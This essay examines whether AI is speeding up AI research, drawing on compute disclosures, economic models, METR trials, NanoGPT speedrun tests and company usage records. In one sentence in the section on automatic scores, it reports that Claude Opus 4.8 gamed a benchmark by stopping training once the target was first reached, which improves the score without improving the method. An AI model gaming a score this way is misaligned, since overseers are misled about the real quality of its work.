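AI companies know how much compute they used, so they could remove one of the largest sources of error. Anthropic disclosed part of this information on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder.

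According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in a post that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that number.

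Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it. The two claims are compatible because final training runs use only a small part of a company's research compute, and a method that saves compute in the final run may have taken a lot of compute to discover. Kaplan's account is therefore good evidence that methods matter, but it does not show that researchers could keep finding better ones without more chips.

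IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

Anthropic did not publish the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot calculate its rate of algorithmic progress. The disclosure also covers only "most" models, which could exclude the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 calculations. The disclosure still led Nesov to cut a guess about the computing power behind the Claude Opus 4 models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Outside studies that overestimated compute by that much would underestimate Anthropic's methods.

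The figures that Kaplan did publish help explain why studies of pretraining alone give low rates. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning after pretraining made much of the difference. It needs compute as well as good methods, and companies have published little about how its benefits grow with compute, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

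*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. It used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times and adds that general capability scores did not speed up to match. Larger training runs, better methods or better data could each make loss fall faster, and their contributions cannot be separated without knowing how much compute each model used.

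### Methods that need large training runs

Estimating by subtraction means assuming that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same proportion in training runs of every size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that some methods save proportionally more in larger runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimates that pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, ten years would bring a 58-fold gain for small runs and a 9,500-fold gain for the largest.

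The clearest case is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on Gundlach and colleagues, explains that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Part of the gain from the Transformer therefore came from the chips that companies bought afterwards. The essay also describes a one-time gain in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistake in how they scaled up training.

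This weakens the case for a research loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. If 1.5 is the right rate when compute doesn't grow, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation rises from 15% to 42%.

Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. Testing the new methods with the old amount of compute would also make the comparison fair. In Davidson's example, a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 calculations does as well as the 2025 methods would with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain from better methods is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

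This modest correction reduces the estimated returns to research effort by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but many estimates are close enough to 1 that a correction of this size could decide whether they fall above or below it. Studies that cover a decade are more exposed to this error, since training compute grew enormously between the discovery of a method and its use in the latest model.

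### When one loop has to wait for the other

The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which a better method is useless until training compute catches up with it, can be written as a simple model:

capability = the smaller of efficiency and compute × compute

The table compares it with ordinary effective compute.

| | Efficiency | Training compute | Effective compute | Capability in the extreme case |
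|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only methods improve | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Only compute grows | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Both double | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The research loop by itself produces the second row. AI researchers double efficiency, but the next model is no more capable, so it does no better research than they did. The loop stalls no matter how easy new methods are to find. If revenue then pays for twice as many chips, capability rises from 10,000 to 40,000, because the company can use the methods it already has. In this model, the research loop needs the economic loop to keep running.

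The two formulas give different results only in the second row, and the history of AI resembles the last row, where methods and compute grow together. Past data can therefore fit both formulas equally well, even though they make opposite predictions about what happens if compute stops growing.

The extreme version is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small training runs is low, but it is still a gain of 50% a year. Better methods might also make finished models cheaper to run, so a company could run more AI researchers even if each was no smarter. The model is most useful as a warning that the progress left over after accounting for compute, if measured while compute was growing fast, may not continue without that growth.

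### Can researchers replace experiments?

Compute may also help researchers discover better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress with spending on compute contributing to algorithmic progress. In this model, a compute slowdown slows AI progress through both smaller training runs and slower discovery of methods. The model assumes that software alone cannot cause explosive progress, so it is not evidence against that possibility.

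The evidence has to come from how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table shows what happens if a company gets 100 times as many equally good researchers but no more compute, at different elasticities of substitution between the two. Both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
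| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data on staff numbers, salaries, training compute and chip rental prices contain fewer than thirty yearly observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy so much more of it that salaries become a smaller share of their budgets.

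In the first version of the analysis, companies' compute per employee rises by 2.58% for each 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute. The standard error is 0.34, so the estimate is strong evidence that researchers and compute are substitutes.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though chips became cheaper. Salaries still shrank as a share of spending, which under this measure suggests that researchers need experiments and cannot replace them. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

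If the elasticity is above 1, the research loop can accelerate when the returns to research effort are high enough. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that the loop can accelerate only if past discoveries make later ones easier in percentage terms. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The first has better data, but its result changes when training compute is added to the analysis, which should not happen if the version is correct. The second depends heavily on a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second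 estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the equation, so the version's very close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it appears.

Both versions have other weaknesses. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many salaries are estimates. Companies also choose their staff and chips together, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The analysis treats all researchers as equally good, so it cannot show what would happen if AI became better than people at choosing experiments.

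If the second version is right, it also weakens Forethought's argument that better algorithms would let AI researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms make experiments more efficient, but they improve the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same. A company could avoid this only if it could learn enough from experiments well below the frontier.

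Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a middle case, an elasticity of 1, with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy them more compute, and that this accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI, but counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

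The division of credit between compute and AI is partly a matter of convention, because the extra compute might not have been worth buying without the AI. But it matters if the supply of chips stops growing, since only the progress due to AI would continue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is for AI companies to ask their research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

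## What controlled tests show about AI doing AI research

When a company's progress speeds up, it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI, because its staff, chips and methods are changing too. Controlled tests avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing who does it, but they are less realistic. Most cover a small, well-defined part of AI research, and the most carefully designed one covers ordinary programming.

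### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They listed real jobs from those projects, such as fixing bugs. The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

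The programmers defined each job before random assignment, so the trial measured how long a fixed piece of work took. Earlier field experiments had found gains of 14% to 51%, but these were gains in measures like lines of code, which AI can increase without more work getting done.

The programmers took 19% longer to do the jobs with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

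This is weak evidence about AI research today. The models are old, and the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they already knew much of what an AI system would have had to work out. The more lasting result is the 39-percentage-point gap between how much AI seemed to help and how much it actually helped. That gap is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup.

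METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

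Leaving out even a few tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves a programmer 5% of the time on each of eight two-hour tasks and cuts a ninth from 20 hours to 2. AI saves 52% of the total time, but if the programmer leaves the ninth task out of the trial, the measured saving would be 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6% from AI, with effects of 5% to 25% in different circumstances. Under one set of assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, the estimate is about 20%. The true effect may be larger, because a reanalysis cannot recover tasks that programmers never submitted. Some programmers also did other work while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took.

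### Making training code run faster

Anthropic has repeated a simpler test with each new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

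The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Progress from one model to the next is more informative because every model had the same task. The comparison with people is incomplete, since Anthropic does not say how fast a skilled person could make the code in a month. The test shows that Claude has become very good at removing waste from code, but a company has probably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for its largest training runs.

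### Agents on an open safety problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more open-ended test, in which it asked a group of Claude agents to find out whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings.

The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If those performances were scored at 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

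However, the agents had far more working time, with 800 hours between them, while two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80. The costs were closer. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, a plausible rate for a junior AI researcher, 80 hours of human work would cost $12,000, not counting compute. The agents therefore did much better for the money, but the test does not show how far the people would have got with more time.

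The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. A safety method that works only on small models is of limited use, and finding out why it fails on larger ones may be the harder research problem. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what would count as a solution.

### Choosing what to try next

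Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to try next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, all from real research sessions between January and March 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

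Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

These figures overstate how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, and the models did better in only about 20% of them. If Mythos Preview's success rates were 64% and 20% in general, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their choices were poor. It could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when its suggestion was better.

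### Code that people have already optimised

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test of optimisation, because people have been improving the same code since May 2024. In this public contest, programmers train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, 82 records had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR (2026) used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to make the code 1% faster, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500.

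METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and let them work alone for up to five days on the March 2026 version of the code. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains came from random variation in running time and disappeared when METR ran the code again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

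The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the estimate for people.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper but probably would not raise the largest speedup they could reach.

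The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which it found by checking where the time was going. The maintainer described most of the others as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

METR's test could be biased in either direction. Earlier AI agents had already contributed to the starting code, which left less for new ones to find, but the companies may have trained their models on NanoGPT, which would inflate the results. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and doesn't cover people and agents working together.

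It does offer a surprising clue about diminishing returns. As the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human effort needed for each further 1% reduction hardly changed. In Jones's law, that implies a β close to zero, which would strongly favour the research loop. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its figures for human effort are shaky because the AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with what contributors remembered.

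### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to write many variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23% and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute through better scheduling.

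The faster code cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%. A 23% speedup removes about a fifth of a program's running time, so the original code must have taken up about 5% of the training run. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instant, the run would have been only about 5% shorter. Still, saving 1% of a very large training run is worth a lot, and 0.7% of Google's compute is many chips.

### Why the easy gains may soon run out

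Cunningham and Shetty of METR compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot works quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, running it longer or buying a second one yields no more apples.

In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

q × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − q) × e^(−hH)

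Here q is the share of improvements the agent can find. H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds improvements for a given amount of money. A appears only in the first term, so spending more on agents cannot reduce the second.

Suppose the agent can find 30% of the improvements, and finds those ten times as fast as a person would on the same budget. The search rates in the table are invented.

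| Amount spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $3,000 | 26% | 29% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400, but a company would do best to switch from agents to people earlier, after spending the first $1,350.

In the apple-picking model, each new AI system brings a burst of progress, and then improvement returns to the human pace until a more capable system arrives. The usual growth models instead imply that better AI permanently speeds up research. The apple-picking model can still produce self-sustaining acceleration if enough improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents, because making them would produce agents capable of still harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty do not know how many such improvements exist. Even their estimates of what agents could contribute in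 March 2026 range from a week to about a month of professional work.

The model helps explain why the speedup was 52-fold on Anthropic's test code but the gain was only 1.5% on NanoGPT, where people and earlier agents had already found most of the easy improvements. But it fits the NanoGPT runs only partly. The older AI models stopped improving early, as it predicts, while the newer ones kept finding gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending added a similar amount, so returns were diminishing, but the agents had not clearly reached a ceiling.

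The model also leaves out two ways people and agents help each other. A researcher's new idea often creates easy work for agents, such as finding the best settings. Agents can also test a researcher's ideas faster, which could matter a great deal because the NanoGPT contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

If agents were already transforming optimisation, public records might show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, although people were discovering security flaws much faster than before. But it counted only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep their best training methods secret.

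### What an automatic score leaves out

Much AI research has no score as clear as a program's running time, and even where a score exists, a high one may not mean useful work. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. On NanoGPT, one of Opus 4.8's tricks was to stop training as soon as the model first reached the target, which shortened the training time without improving the method. A person who knows what the score is meant to measure can reject such tricks, but an agent that only maximises the score has no reason to.

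Trying many variants is also practical only when each one can be scored quickly and at low cost. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so GPT-5.5 could try about 650 variants. Testing a new pretraining method on a leading model can cost millions of dollars. At $1 million each, 650 tests would cost $650 million, so choosing which few variants to test would matter far more than testing many.

Researchers also have to find the cause of a failure when nobody knows where to look. Cunningham and colleagues note that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who were given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Claude's success with Anthropic's crashing training jobs shows that models can sometimes do this work, but we can't tell how often from a single case.

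The most valuable ideas may be those that also work outside the test. In October 2024, people working on NanoGPT developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training. It cut the contest's training time by 21%, and developers later used it in far larger models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2. Cunningham and Shetty describe two AI-made records that saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Comparing these with Muon is a little unfair to the AI agents, because Muon came when there was much more left to improve. The recent human contributions that METR asked about averaged only 1.6%. But the maintainer expected most of the agents' changes to be less useful for other models.

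Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction. None of these tests directly measures how much AI speeds up research that people direct. METR would like to compare people with and without AI on the same optimisation problem, which is closer to how laboratories work. Its second trial suggests that the main difficulty would be finding researchers willing to work without AI.

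## What company records and staff surveys show about faster AI research

Without running a trial, AI companies can count how much code their staff produce, how many experiments they run, and how much compute their coding agents use. These records cover the real work of building leading models, which controlled tests only imitate. But the records have no comparison group, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

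### Claude's share of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and other automatic tools produced part of the rest.

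A high share of code written by Claude does not by itself show a speedup. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but output hasn't changed. Anthropic's figure for output per engineer is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. This timing strongly suggests that AI caused most of the increase.

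Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and changes in the mix of tasks can also affect the rate.

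More code also creates more work for reviewers, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than time to pursue them.

### How much faster staff think they are

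In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and that METR's research shows programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

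METR (2026) got lower answers when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

Both answers can be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's essential work from 40 hours a week to 20, and the researcher spends the other 20 hours making interactive charts. The charts would have taken 100 hours without AI, so the researcher does 140 hours of tasks in 40 hours, which is 3.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 10 hours of essential work done without AI, the value of the week's work has risen by only a quarter.

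Similarly, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it was probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. But the poll was much larger than the surveys published with two earlier Anthropic models, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) had criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence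 about the level of risk.

METR's own survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, but people who worked at METR or knew its staff responded far more often. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

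Respondents also estimated that their uplift a year earlier, in March 2025, was about 1.3. METR's trial, running at the time, found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the respondents could still be right, but the discrepancy is a reason to trust the upward trend in the surveys more than the size of any one answer. METR recommends asking managers instead, since they see what a whole team delivers.

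### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about how much they gain from it. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. That would be more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

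Until June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for every person. However, an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and an agent can spend many hours on something a researcher would have abandoned.

OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The announcement, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, does not include the share itself. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect the research budget, but a rise from 0.1% to 10% would take a good deal of compute away from experiments.

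This is still better evidence of usefulness than an opinion poll. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments or paying customers, so it would be unlikely to keep giving them to agents that its researchers found useless. But OpenAI might overestimate the agents' value for the same reason that programmers do, and the usage figures would look the same either way.

OpenAI's agents did more of every type of work it tracked, including writing research code and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for all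 of the increase.

### From more code to faster progress

Code is only part of research. In a note published by METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as useful per line as the old, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

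This result depends surprisingly little on how easily extra code can make up for other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The table shows results for three elasticities of substitution under the same assumptions, plus the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed to explain eight times the code | Increase in research output |
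|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 5-fold | 2.9-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write eight times as much of it unless coding has become extremely fast. The larger speedup in coding then makes up for the weaker substitution.

The other assumptions matter more. If coding took a third of researchers' time instead of half, the increase would be 2-fold, and if it took a fifth, 1.5-fold. If half of the new code were useless, the 2.8 would also fall to 2. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. One reply to the note suggests that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before, in which case much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail. But Kwa also assumes AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low.

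Making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than 2.8 times, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and on larger training runs. The next table estimates how the eightfold figure would affect progress in the models, using Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which gives research labour an exponent of 0.55.

| What is growing | Increase | Assumption behind the step |
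|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8-fold | Anthropic's count |
| Research output per person | 2.8-fold | Half of research time went on coding |
| Speed at which methods improve | 1.8-fold | No change in staff numbers or research compute |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.5-fold | Methods had produced 60% of earlier progress |

These steps are imprecise, but they show that producing eight times as much code is compatible with models improving only one and a half times as fast. That would still be a large change, with three years of progress happening in two.

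### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used measure of how fast models are improving is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Doing well on harder tests earns a higher score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 154.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 154 is not 18% better than one that scores 130. The most useful way to express the difference is in effective compute. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of a model's compute adds about 4.5 points, so the 24-point gap between these two models corresponds to about a 40-fold increase in effective compute.

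Anthropic has its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's scores at the top of the scale. If so, Anthropic's version is the better guide to the research loop, because improving AI takes a lot of coding.

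### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR used Anthropic's version in the closest outside study so far of how fast a company's research is moving. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and saw internal data on staff numbers, AI use and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

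The scores themselves have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

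METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, that means AI added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else added 0.2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this does not rule out research compute, which caused much of the acceleration according to Tadepalli's analysis.

An earlier acceleration is another reason for caution about the cause. Epoch AI found that its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning. That acceleration was about as large as the one METR measured, though AI did far less of the research then. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the doubling it measured comes on top of the earlier one. Still,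 the earlier case shows that a new way of training models can speed up progress without a stronger research loop.

Outsiders cannot check METR's judgement. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which the calculations below depend on.

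Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company could plausibly be above 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a reader who took "not yet" to mean well short of a doubling would have been misled.

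### The calibration, step by step

A company can double its rate of progress once and still have a research loop too weak to sustain further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation tests the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities, which must come to more than 1:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better methods > 1

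Their returns of 1 depend on research effort tripling each year, as algorithmic efficiency does. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

The last quantity comes from the slope of the index, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency (6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of efficiency). They assume that better methods raise a model's score as much as the equivalent increase in training compute would.

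The condition then becomes 1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. This is because a company needs about 15% more efficiency to gain a point, and with returns of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress at a steady percentage rate. Progress speeds up if a one-point gain adds more than 15% to research effort. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

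Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if Anthropic's research became 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

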